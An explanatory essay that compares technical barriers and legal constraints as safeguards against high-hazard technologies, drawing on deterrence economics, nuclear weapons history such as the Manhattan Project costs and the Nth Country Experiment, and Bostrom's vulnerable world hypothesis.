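# Technical barriers and legal constraints as safeguards for high-hazard technologies

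## What technical barriers and legal constraints are

Technical barriers and legal constraints are two means of keeping people from doing something harmful. A technical barrier makes the act difficult or impossible, while a legal constraint leaves it possible but threatens a penalty afterwards. For example, a landowner can put a fence around a field to make it hard to enter, or rely on trespass law to deter people from entering. Similarly, a manufacturer can build a limiter into a car so that it cannot go faster than 100 miles per hour, or a legislature can set a speed limit, with fines for drivers the police catch.

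A high-hazard technology is one whose misuse or accident could kill very large numbers of people. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, and some work on pathogens is another. Governments and researchers disagree about whether the most capable AI systems also qualify. Some of these technologies have stayed in few hands because they are hard to build, which is a technical barrier. Others have because treaties and criminal statutes restrict them, which are legal constraints. Many have for both reasons. The distinction matters because different pressures weaken each kind of safeguard.

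A technical barrier is a physical or technological obstacle that makes an act difficult or impossible, regardless of the rules. A legal constraint is a rule backed by sanctions, such as a statute, a licence requirement, an export control or a treaty. As a rough test, an obstacle is a technical barrier if it would remain after every relevant rule lapsed.

### Latent and explicit constraints

Much of the vocabulary for this comparison comes from privacy law. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, the legal scholar Harry Surden (2007) argues that people keep losing kinds of privacy that no statute had granted them because society had unknowingly relied on information being difficult to get. One of his examples is paper court files. A single case can generate hundreds or thousands of documents, some containing social security numbers or financial details. The public was free to read them, but that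 meant visiting the records office, asking a clerk for one large file after another and searching thousands of pages by eye, which was too much trouble for anyone to do often. The protection weakened when searchable copies appeared on public websites, even though no law had been repealed.

Surden calls such obstacles "structural constraints" and divides them by origin. An explicit constraint is one that somebody made on purpose, such as a fence or an encryption algorithm. A latent constraint is an unplanned by-product of the present state of technology. Plainer names for the two are engineered barrier and latent barrier. (The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear facilities, makes a related but different distinction between the intrinsic features of a nuclear system and the extrinsic measures that states take around it.) In Surden's other main example of a latent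 barrier, sequencing a stranger's DNA to look for disease risks took so many resources in 2007 that society could do without a specific rule against it. Surden already thought this constraint fragile, because it depended on a technology that was changing fast.

According to Surden, structural constraints differ from law in violability and self-enforcement. Violability is the degree to which a person can do the forbidden thing despite the constraint. People can break nearly any law, but they cannot delete a record using a computer program that has no command for doing so. Self-enforcement means that the constraint works without officials. A speed limit needs police officers, prosecutors and courts to enforce it, whereas a speed limiter detects and prevents excess speed in one operation.

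Surden draws here on Edward Cheng's *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior* (2006), which uses the mailbox as an example. Cheng imagines that the post office collects outgoing letters in open wicker baskets and that nosy neighbours keep reading them. Stealing mail is a federal crime in the United States, but there would be far too many baskets for the police to watch. They would end up guarding a few as traps, and the legislature would raise the penalties for the unlucky few who were caught. Steel boxes with hinged openings remove most of the problem, because hardly anyone thinks a stranger's letters are worth the effort.

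The mailbox also shows a weakness in the claim that structural constraints are inviolable. Surden describes them as nearly binary, meaning that a constraint prevents the conduct when present and nothing hinders the conduct when it is absent. This holds for his speed limiter because he assumes that the driver cannot circumvent it. Cheng, by contrast, accepts that a thief with a lockpick or an acetylene torch will get into a steel mailbox, because the steel still reduces the number of thieves to a determined few whom the police can then pursue.

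This division of labour is reasonable for stolen letters, but it works badly for a technology with which one determined group could kill on a vast scale, because the few people Cheng leaves to the police would then be most of the danger. Surden's definition of a latent constraint also needs adjusting for such technologies. He counts an activity as constrained when it is effectively impossible "on a widespread basis", even though a private detective with enough time could always have read the court file. That gap was tolerable for privacy, but anyone judging a barrier around a high-hazard technology has to ask whether it would stop the most capable actor who wants to cross it, not just the average person.

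### Four regulators

Social norms and markets also shape conduct, alongside law and structure. In *The New Chicago School*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1998) proposed an approach to regulation that combined economic accounts of behaviour with accounts based on social norms. He set out the resulting scheme of four regulators in *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999), a paper on cyberspace. Law regulates through the threat of punishment by the state, and social norms through the threat of disapproval or exclusion by a community. Markets regulate through price. The fourth regulator, which Lessig calls architecture, is the physical world as people find it, including the parts that other people made. For example, walls keep a snoop from seeing into a house, and weight keeps a thief from carrying off a large object. Surden uses the same category but calls it "structure", because "architecture"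 might suggest an architect, which latent barriers do not have.

Law, norms, prices and physical obstacles constrain people at different times. Law works by threatening punishment after the act. Norms do too, although people who have absorbed a norm also hold themselves back beforehand. Prices and physical obstacles constrain people during the act itself. Lessig points out, for example, that a person cannot walk through a brick wall and be punished for it afterwards.

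Law, social norms, cost and technical limits can all bear on one decision. A virologist might forgo a dangerous experiment because a statute forbids it, because her colleagues would shun her, because she cannot afford the materials, or because no existing equipment can do the job. In each case, an outside observer sees only that the experiment did not take place. To credit the statute, the observer has to show that the other three constraints would not have been enough to prevent it. The same problem applies to any claim that a treaty, or the difficulty of the engineering, has kept a weapon rare.

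Law can also act through the other regulators. Lessig gives the example of a government that wants people to smoke less. It can ban smoking directly, or it can use the market by taxing cigarettes, change the norm by paying for advertisements, or alter the cigarette's "architecture" by making manufacturers reduce the nicotine. The nicotine requirement is a mixed safeguard because the manufacturer faces a legal constraint, which it can choose to break, while the smoker gets a weaker cigarette.

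### How law deters

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker treated crime as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if its expected utility to him exceeds what he could get by putting his time and resources to some other use. Offenders, on this view, need not have unusual motives; their costs and benefits are different. Becker worked with one overall probability of conviction, which Surden divides into two steps, detection and conviction. Leaving aside the alternative uses of the offender's time, the condition is that a person violates the law when

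gain > chance of detection × chance of conviction once detected × penalty.

Suppose a trader would make $100,000 by exporting a controlled machine without a licence. The authorities detect one such export in five, they convict half of those they detect, and the fine is $600,000. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × $600,000, or $60,000, so the trader still gains $40,000 on average and exports the machine. A government that wants to stop him can push the expected penalty above $100,000 by raising either the fine above $1 million or the chance of detection above one in three.

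Raising the fine does not seem to work as well in practice as raising the chance of detection, although the two are interchangeable in theory and a higher fine is much cheaper to arrange. Cheng reviews research on ordinary crime and finds that certainty of detection matters far more than severity of punishment; one survey he cites concluded that the length of sentences has no effect on crime levels. People do not notice small changes in penalties, and police and prosecutors are reluctant to apply very large penalties for minor offences. Most of this evidence concerns common offenders, so it is unclear how far it applies to states or arms traffickers.

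There is also a limit to how much a penalty can deter. The economist Steven Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, observed that the fine needed to deter someone may exceed everything he owns. If the trader is worth $700,000, a $1 million fine threatens him with a loss of only $700,000. With a one-in-ten chance of punishment, the expected penalty is then $70,000, and he still exports. This is a reason for having prisons, but the deterrent effect of prison is limited too. In an example from *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* (Shavell, 2014), a crime is worth 10 to the offender and a prison term is equivalent to a loss of 20. To deter someone who faces a single term, the state must punish at least half of all offenders. If the crime is worth 50 and the prison term is unchanged, even certain punishment won't deter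 him, because he gains more than he loses. Shavell calls a person "undeterrable" when no probability of sanctions would stop him.

For high-hazard technologies, the most important case is an actor who expects little or no penalty. An attacker who expects to die in the attack has nothing to lose from a prison sentence, and a government that no court can reach does not expect to face one. The penalty in Becker's condition is then zero or close to it, so better policing, which raises only the chance of detection, adds little or nothing to deterrence, and almost any gain is enough to make the act worthwhile.

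The law can also restrain such people by imprisoning them. Shavell shows that imprisonment can prevent crimes even where the chance of capture is too low to deter, because a person in prison cannot commit the next offence. But his model assumes a series of offences, and the first does its harm before the offender is imprisoned. Where a single act could kill a great many people, imprisoning the offender prevents that harm only if the law punishes preparation and the authorities discover it in time.

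A technical barrier adds a term that does not depend on fear. Surden and Lessig both treat regulators as ways of imposing costs, so the cost of getting past the barrier can go on the same side of the condition as the expected penalty:

gain > cost of overcoming the barrier + expected penalty.

If the manufacturer fits each machine with a lock that costs $50,000 to defeat, the trader who stands to gain $100,000 and expects a penalty of $60,000 faces a total cost of $110,000 and stays out of the business. Neither the lock nor the law would have stopped him alone. A determined buyer who does not fear punishment faces only the $50,000 cost of the lock and will pay it, but a buyer who can raise no more than $40,000 cannot, however badly he wants the machine. A high enough barrier limits what people are able to do, whereas deterrence works by changing what they want to do.

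### Strength, durability and three other measures

Safeguards can be compared on strength and durability, among other things. Strength is how reliably a safeguard stops the act while the safeguard is in force. Durability is how long it keeps that strength as technology and politics change. Surden argues that structure is the stronger regulator but the less durable one, because it works by making an act difficult, and anything that makes the act easier weakens it. A long record without a breach is therefore good evidence of past strength but much poorer evidence of durability. For example, the court files' record of protecting privacy might have looked very good in the years before the files went online.

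Three further measures are useful. Visibility of failure is how soon people notice that a safeguard has stopped working. Breadth is how much harmless activity a safeguard blocks. Reversibility is how easily people can restore a safeguard after losing it, or remove it if it proves to be a mistake. The two ways of slowing down a car show how one safeguard can be better than another on some of the five measures and worse on others.

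| Measure | Speed limit | Built-in limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Drivers exceed it when they think the risk worth taking | Stops every driver who cannot disable it |
| Durability | Lasts while legislators keep it and police enforce it | Lasts until a cheap way round it spreads |
| Visibility of failure | Repeal is public; slack enforcement is less so | A disabled limiter may go unnoticed until the car speeds |
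| Breadth | Forbids some safe driving, though a court can excuse an emergency | Makes no exception for an emergency |
| Reversibility | One vote can restore or abolish it | Changing it means altering every car |

Both laws and technical barriers can fail either visibly or unnoticed. When a legislature repeals a privacy law, it does so in public, and everyone knows who has lost what. Surden notes that the loss of a latent barrier often enters public debate only after the fact, because policymakers had never realised they were relying on it. A law can also lose its effect while its text stays the same, as when the overstretched police forces Cheng describes ignore many minor offences. Some engineered barriers fail visibly, such as a fence with a hole in it.

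Legal limits can forbid harmless conduct along with harmful conduct. Surden's example is a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which forbids driving at 67 even when that would be safe. Legislators accept this because a single number is easy to administer. Latent barriers tend to be even less precise because nobody designed them for a purpose. In 2007, the cost of sequencing DNA hindered medical research as well as prying. Surden infers that when a latent barrier falls, society should forbid only the uses known to be harmful, rather than simply rebuild the barrier in law. He calls this principle "least constraint". It is attractive where officials can tell harmful uses from harmless ones early enough to step in. With a high-hazard technology they may not be able to, which makes a broad safeguard harder to give up.

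Surden's discussion of copyright bears on reversibility, although he does not treat it as a measure. Copying a book or a photograph used to be slow and expensive. Photocopiers, personal computers and the internet made it cheap, and publishers responded with digital rights management, software that restricts copying. Surden reads this as an attempt to replace a lost latent barrier with an engineered one. The old barrier needed no upkeep from publishers, but the new one has to be designed, installed and defended against people who want to break it. A lapsed law is easier to restore in principle, if there are enough votes, but by then the people it restrained may already have what they wanted.

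### Two hard cases

Secrets are hard to classify because the same secret can be a technical barrier for some people and a matter of legal constraint for others. Suppose a dozen engineers know how to carry out a dangerous process and a statute forbids them to reveal it. If the statute lapsed, outsiders would still not know the method and would have to spend money, time and talent rediscovering it. For them the secret is a technical barrier, latent to the extent that the method is hard to find and engineered where the engineers have encrypted their files. The engineers already know the method, so only the statute, and perhaps some loyalty to one another, keeps them from revealing it. The barrier for outsiders lasts only as long as the engineers keep quiet, and it is very hard to restore afterwards, because a court can imprison an engineer who publishes the method but cannot make readers forget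 it. Surden's court files were the opposite case, legally open to everyone but hidden in practice.

The second case is a high price caused by a tax, which is a legal constraint that works through the market, like the cigarette tax in Lessig's example. Suppose a machine would sell for $100,000 but costs $1 million because the government taxes it heavily. This feels like a technical barrier to the buyer, because he faces it at the moment of purchase and can't get the machine without the money, however little he fears the police. But the price would collapse if the tax lapsed, whereas a machine that costs $1 million because its parts are very hard to make would still cost $1 million.

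The same buyers may be able to afford either machine, but the two differ in how a seller could undercut the price. A smuggler willing to risk the penalty can sell the taxed machine for a fraction of $1 million and still make a profit, so the strength of the tax again depends on Becker's condition, this time applied to the seller. To undercut the other machine, a seller would first have to find a cheaper way to make the parts.

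## Scarce materials and costly equipment

Some dangerous acts require a material or machine that very few people can get. If it has no substitute, people who lack it cannot carry out the act, however well they understand the rest of the task. Nuclear weapons, the best-documented example, all require fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium.

### Why fissile material is the bottleneck

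Weapons-grade uranium and plutonium do not exist in nature, and making them is very hard. The nuclear security scholar Matthew Bunn told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he thought making them was well beyond any plausible terrorist group (openparliament.ca). Designing a weapon is easier, at least for a state. The Carnegie Endowment (2001), a think tank, judged that most states could draw up a blueprint for an early type of atomic bomb, and noted that American college students had produced plausible designs from unclassified information. It called fissile material "the major technical barrier". Better help with design therefore achieves little by itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models AI as quickly shortening the design work, while physics and the throughput of material still set hard limits.

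The accounts of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, show that the main difficulty was producing the nuclear material. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the programme's cost at $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, took $1.19 billion of this, and Hanford in Washington State, which produced plutonium, took $390 million. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took $74 million, or about 4 percent. Bunn estimates that more than 90 percent of the work and money went into making material. The two production sites account for 84 percent of the spending, and the figure reaches 90 percent only if the heavy-water plants and an item called "special operating materials" are included.

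K-25, one of three enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, cost about $500 million and employed 12,000 people. According to the US Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building*, it measured half a mile by 1,000 feet, larger than the Pentagon, and construction began before the engineers had finished designing the process. Alex Wellerstein (2013) found in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that the project employed 125,310 people at its peak and probably about half a million in all by August 1945. Los Alamos accounted for a couple of thousand at most.

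No private group could have paid for the American bomb project, but a great power could. Wellerstein puts the cost at a little under 1 percent of what the United States spent on the Second World War, and by Brookings' figures the country spent about three times as much on tanks as on the bomb. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet Union used about 600,000 people on its own bomb, which it tested four years after the Americans tested theirs.

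### Plants too large to hide

A plant on this scale is also hard to conceal. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, the CIA officer Henry Lowenhaupt describes how an analyst measured a Soviet enrichment plant from a magazine photograph. In August 1958 Charles Reeves, who had once run the control station for Boston's electricity, noticed a picture of the control room for the Urals power grid. A diagram of the grid covered one wall, and the censor had taped over the names and meters.

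Reeves spent months matching the diagram against about a hundred Soviet newspaper and journal articles, reports from returned prisoners of war, and photographs of power lines. By April 1959 he estimated that the uranium plant at Verkh Neyvinsk drew 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15 percent. The plant's output was proportional to the power it used, so the estimate also indicated how much uranium the Soviet Union could enrich. That July an American U-2 spy plane photographed the site, and the pictures showed that his estimate was only about 10 percent too high.

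In Becker's terms, a plant that needs a city's worth of electricity raises the chance of detection. Scarce materials therefore help law enforcement as well as blocking people directly, because inspectors and intelligence agencies can concentrate on a few large sites. But this advantage depends on the production method, and the centrifuges that later spread need far less space and power. Detection alone also does not stop production. The Soviet plant went on enriching uranium even though the Americans measured it very accurately.

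### Barriers to groups and barriers to states

Fissile material is much harder for some states to obtain than for others. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons*, points out that a country able to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes can usually produce enough for a weapon. Such a country has already overcome most of the technical barrier, so its restraint depends mainly on how it judges the risks and benefits, including the legal ones.

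A terrorist group cannot build an enrichment plant, but it may be able to get fissile material another way. William Tobey, a former US nuclear security official, says the material can be made, stolen or bought, and notes that Al Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both took an interest in nuclear weapons. Bunn told the Canadian committee that government studies in several countries had found it plausible that a well-organised group with the material could make a crude and unsafe device. He added that some American facilities have to keep intruders from even reaching the material, in case they set off an explosion inside the building.

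The difficulty of making fissile material is a latent barrier, but only guards, locks and criminal law keep people from stealing what governments have already made. The huge cost of enrichment therefore protects against a terrorist group only while those safeguards hold, because a group that steals the material does not need an enrichment plant.

### "Easy nukes"

The energy released by a nuclear explosion is surprisingly cheap. The physicist Michael Nielsen calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that a one-kiloton explosion releases about as much energy as $50,000 worth of wholesale electricity. Nuclear weapons are expensive because the only known ways of getting that energy out of atoms all at once are expensive, and nobody in 1930 could have known that there would be no cheaper way.

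In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, Szilard also realises that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. This is physically impossible, as far as anyone knows, but it lets Bostrom remove the need for scarce materials and costly equipment while leaving the rest of the world as it was.

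Szilard first tries secrecy. Few other physicists will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Meanwhile physics advances, and before long any inventive science student could work the method out.

He then turns to the government, as he did in real life with Albert Einstein's help. Suppose the president manages to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, without explaining the ban to the public. Universities have to close their physics departments. Some of the physicists who lose their jobs guess the reason, and eventually one tells his friends or publishes it. Even if no American talked, scientists in other countries would make the same discovery.

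Bostrom imagines a world in which people can build nuclear bombs from metal, glass and batteries. No modern society can do without metal. A government could ban glass production and confiscate batteries, but pieces of glass would remain for years and some people would hide their batteries. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities in the meantime, and the authorities respond with informants, frequent home raids and on-the-spot executions for possessing forbidden materials. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until hardly anyone can still build a bomb.

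Blowing up a city is illegal in this story, as it is in reality, and the penalties are, if anything, harsher. But the police in the story have to restrain almost everyone, whereas real governments can concentrate on a small number of plants, stockpiles and specialists.

### What law would have to do

Bostrom generalises from the story to his vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his term for the present state of affairs, which he defines by three features. First, states cannot watch their own populations closely enough to prevent nearly all serious crimes by individuals and small groups. Second, nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and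 governments have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

A more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, he would expect civilisation to last only a few years.

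Members of the apocalyptic residual are Shavell's undeterrable offenders, so Bostrom concludes that the state would have to stop them before they acted. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers send police or a drone when they see something suspicious. He estimates that such a system could watch the whole world for about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of global output. For the worst technologies, one unmonitored country would be enough for disaster, so some form of effective global governance would have to make every state take part. Governments might have to build all this before anyone knew of a specific danger, because a dangerous discovery could leave them only days or hours to respond.

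Bostrom does not say the world should do this. He acknowledges that the same powers could help despots suppress rebellion, and that a bad ideology might permanently capture a world government. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

In a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted the popular claim that small groups are becoming able to do increasing damage, because nobody had shown him a data series with such a trend. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could have 2,000 years earlier. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors and noted that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

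This is good evidence against the claim that the world has already become more vulnerable in this way. It is much weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns a discovery nobody has yet made. The need for the support teams Sandberg describes is itself a barrier, but it is unclear whether such teams will always be necessary.

Hanson also objects to the method. He cites the lawyers' saying that "bad cases make bad law" and worries that policymakers who reason from very unlikely extremes will reason badly. If they imagine unlikely disasters that more governance would prevent, he thinks they should look just as hard for unlikely disasters that it would cause. Bostrom mentions some of these but deliberately does not weigh them, so he gives one reason for stronger policing without settling whether it is sufficient.

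Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously than Hanson. He asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe, and suggests that they could exist without anyone suspecting it. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium, each grain coated in a thin inert layer. Its inhabitants would rarely see a fire, but once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a blaze that spread across the sands. Nielsen admits that he has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how people could mistake ignorance for safety. He calls the rival view the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under the semi-anarchic default condition.

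He is much less willing than Bostrom to accept universal surveillance for the sake of safety, given the history of organisations like the Stasi, the East German secret police. He suspects there are other solutions but does not name them. He asks whether someone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect preparations for a catastrophe while strongly guaranteeing people's liberties. Outside oversight and dividing the work among bodies with different motives might prevent some of the familiar abuses. This is a proposal for research, so nobody could rely on it yet if a cheap weapon appeared.

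### How the number of capable actors changes the risk

A simple model shows how much more law has to do as a capability spreads. Suppose N actors are each able to cause a disaster, and each has the same chance p of doing so in a given year. One actor gets through the year without causing a disaster with probability 1 − p. If the actors are independent, all N of them do so with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one disaster in the year is therefore

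P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos used this model to estimate how long a civilisation would last if many people could end it. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he worked through cases with p at one in a million and either 3,000 or 30,000 capable biologists. The table adds a smaller and a larger group.

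| Capable actors (N) | Chance of disaster per year | Time until a disaster is as likely as not | Cut in p needed for a yearly risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | About 6,900 years | None |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 231 years | 30-fold |
| 30,000 | 3% | 23 years | 300-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | About 8 months | 10,000-fold |

When the risk P is small, it is roughly N × p, where N is the number of actors able to act and p is the probability that each one does. Ten times as many actors therefore means about ten times the risk. A scarce material keeps N low, while deterrence lowers p. If the material stops being scarce, p has to fall in proportion to the rise in N to keep the risk the same. If N rose from 100 to a million, each actor would have to become about 10,000 times less likely to act.

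This is harder because actors do not all have the same p. Suppose that 99 percent of the original risk comes from people who fear punishment and 1 percent from people who do not. Even if the law deterred the first group perfectly, the million actors would still have about a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, 100 times the target. Deterrence alone could reduce the risk to 0.01 percent only if people who do not fear punishment accounted for no more than one ten-thousandth of the original risk.

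The model can still be used when actors' chances are unequal. Sotos shows that, as long as nobody's p is above about 0.1, an actor three times as dangerous as the rest can be counted as three actors. But one capable person who is certain to act makes disaster certain, however harmless everyone else is.

If actors' decisions are not independent, the risk can be higher or lower than the formula implies. If one attack inspires others, the risk in later years is higher. If many people would act only in response to the same event, such as a war, their attacks bunch together and more years have none. Uncertainty about p also lowers the yearly risk. If p is equally likely to be zero for everyone or two in a million for everyone, the average is still one in a million, but the yearly risk with a million actors is 43 percent instead of 63.

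The inputs are also very uncertain. Nobody has measured p, and Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low for people who know how to end civilisation. For N, he counted the scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. This was a proxy for the number of people who could exploit some civilisation-ending technique that nobody has yet described. The count is generous, because publishing papers does not show that someone could carry out the whole task, and if the task needs a team, N should count teams instead of people. But if N grows by 1 percent a year, Sotos calculates that a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190.

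The model fits states less well than individuals. Governments watch one another, so one country's weapons programme can make its rival more likely to start one, while the threat of retaliation can make both less likely to attack. States are also so few that their number, N, matters less than the probability that each one acts, p. For nuclear weapons, Sotos estimates that about two actors could end civilisation, the leaders of the United States and Russia. If each had a 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the combined risk would be about 2 percent, the same as from 20,000 individuals at one in a million each.

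Keeping fissile material scarce does not reduce that 2 percent, because both governments already have the weapons. Bostrom treats this as a separate kind of vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction. His example is a Cold War in which either side could have tracked and destroyed the other's missile submarines. Each government would then have had a reason to strike first, even if no one else could build a bomb.

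## Skill and organisation as barriers

Where a group can steal or buy a scarce material, or where the material was never scarce, the remaining technical barriers are skill and organisation. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi raised this problem in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They saw alarming but inconclusive evidence that the former Soviet Union was losing control of its fissile material. If terrorists or aspiring nuclear states could buy enough of it, a great deal would depend on what else they needed to know.

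### Knowledge on paper, in people and in organisations

Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, so they can pass it on in a document or computer file without meeting the recipient. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has fully written down, and perhaps nobody could. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi give the example of riding a bicycle, which parents teach by showing the child what to do and accepting some falls, rather than by giving a long list of instructions. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they note that some laboratory procedures require such specific skill that even an experienced scientist needs either a teacher in the room or a long period of trial and error.

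Running a research organisation takes yet another kind of ability. Michael Aaron Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a nation needs to build a nuclear weapon, including material, scientists, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A government could employ excellent engineers and still fail because it sets them to work on rival projects, or because nobody dares to report a bad result.

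Explicit knowledge, tacit knowledge and organisation are all mostly latent barriers. An outsider can copy explicit knowledge in seconds once it leaks, whereas tacit knowledge takes a teacher or years of practice. Nobody can copy a well-run organisation, although a patient government can build one. Even after a method has leaked, a government can therefore use the law to try to stop the few people with the relevant skill from working abroad.

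### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the two American nuclear weapons design laboratories, ran the Nth Country Experiment to test how far explicit knowledge alone would take a newcomer. The name came from American analysts' worry about which country, and then how many countries, would get the bomb next. The laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources.

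The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes how the experiment worked. In the spring of 1964, Livermore assigned the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had both recently finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but they could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because a weapons designer's raised eyebrow might have revealed that they were on the wrong track. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), they could also describe a test they wanted, and experienced bomb designers would calculate the result and send it back.

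The work took three years instead of the one Livermore had expected, and ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test" of a paper design. After the final briefing, James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told the two remaining physicists that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Dobson remembered him comparing it to Hiroshima.

Other experts were less convinced. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes a critique by the reviewers F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, which Livermore included in its report. The laboratory's calculations differed from some of the physicists' numbers, and the reviewers thought the physicists' confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out that nothing in the report implies that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work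 as planned. Frank, however, called the experiment a success when he introduced the later briefings. Censors have removed most of the technical content from both documents, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

Even if Frank was right, the experiment shows only that very good physicists could make a lot of progress on paper. When asked whether any three physicists would have done as well, he said no, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They had some advantages over the Manhattan Project's scientists, because they knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of later research. But they never had to build anything. In their report, they took for granted a complex of factories and workshops, and estimated that the plants to produce the plutonium would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, including the wages of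 several hundred people.

Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was access to fissile material, not scientific know-how. The claim about fissile material is well supported, but the experiment cannot establish that know-how was not a limiting factor, because nobody had to machine a part or find out why one had failed. Frank himself thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that transferring knowledge and understanding was much harder.

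### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

People often say that nobody can uninvent the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi disputed this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the article that became the chapter in *Knowing Machines*. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Designing and building nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
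2. Tacit knowledge exists only in the people who have it, and it decays unless they practise it and train successors.
3. If design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, this knowledge could therefore disappear.
4. Anyone who wanted nuclear weapons afterwards would have to go through something like the original invention again, even with the old documents and hardware to hand.

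Nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in this limited sense. The paper does not claim that such a pause is likely, and it leaves aside whether one would be desirable.

Their evidence for the first premise begins with the Manhattan Project. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but much of the laboratory's staff ended up working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Designing the bomb cost far less than producing the material for it, but cost is a poor measure of this barrier because a skill may cost little to use and still be unavailable to people outside the group that has it.

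In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb's design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave their work top priority, but they took four years to reproduce the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also tried to copy the bomb, but it took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended up with a significantly different design.

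These delays are weaker evidence than they seem. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this alone took a massive effort. The dates do not show how much of the four years was spent on producing material and how much on acquiring skill. The British delay is also hard to interpret, because several British scientists had worked on the original bomb and brought some of the tacit knowledge home. Either a few individuals could not carry enough of it, or Britain lacked something else, such as material, money or industrial capacity.

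The sociologists' evidence for the second premise comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then a computer program for designing American weapons could contain a million lines of code, but the designers insisted that it did not replace human judgement. The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling as people retired. Nuclear tests helped designers learn whether their judgement was good, and many dreaded having to rely on simulations instead. The interviews are valuable for understanding how designers work, but people whose careers depend on a skill are not neutral judges of whether a computer could replace it.

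The third premise requires every nuclear power to stop designing weapons, and not to resume before the last designers have died. People would still practise related skills in civil nuclear power, explosives and computing. It is hard to say how much of the weapons knowledge could be recovered from these fields.

The fourth premise is probably too strong if it means that a second invention would be as hard as the first. A future team would know that the bomb had worked, which is the advantage the Livermore physicists thought they had over the Manhattan Project, and it would also have the open literature. In their newspaper article, MacKenzie and Spinardi make the more modest claim that reinvention would be much harder than people commonly think. They also say their research does not rule out someone building a crude device reasonably quickly by taking short cuts, as South Africa's programme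 did to some extent.

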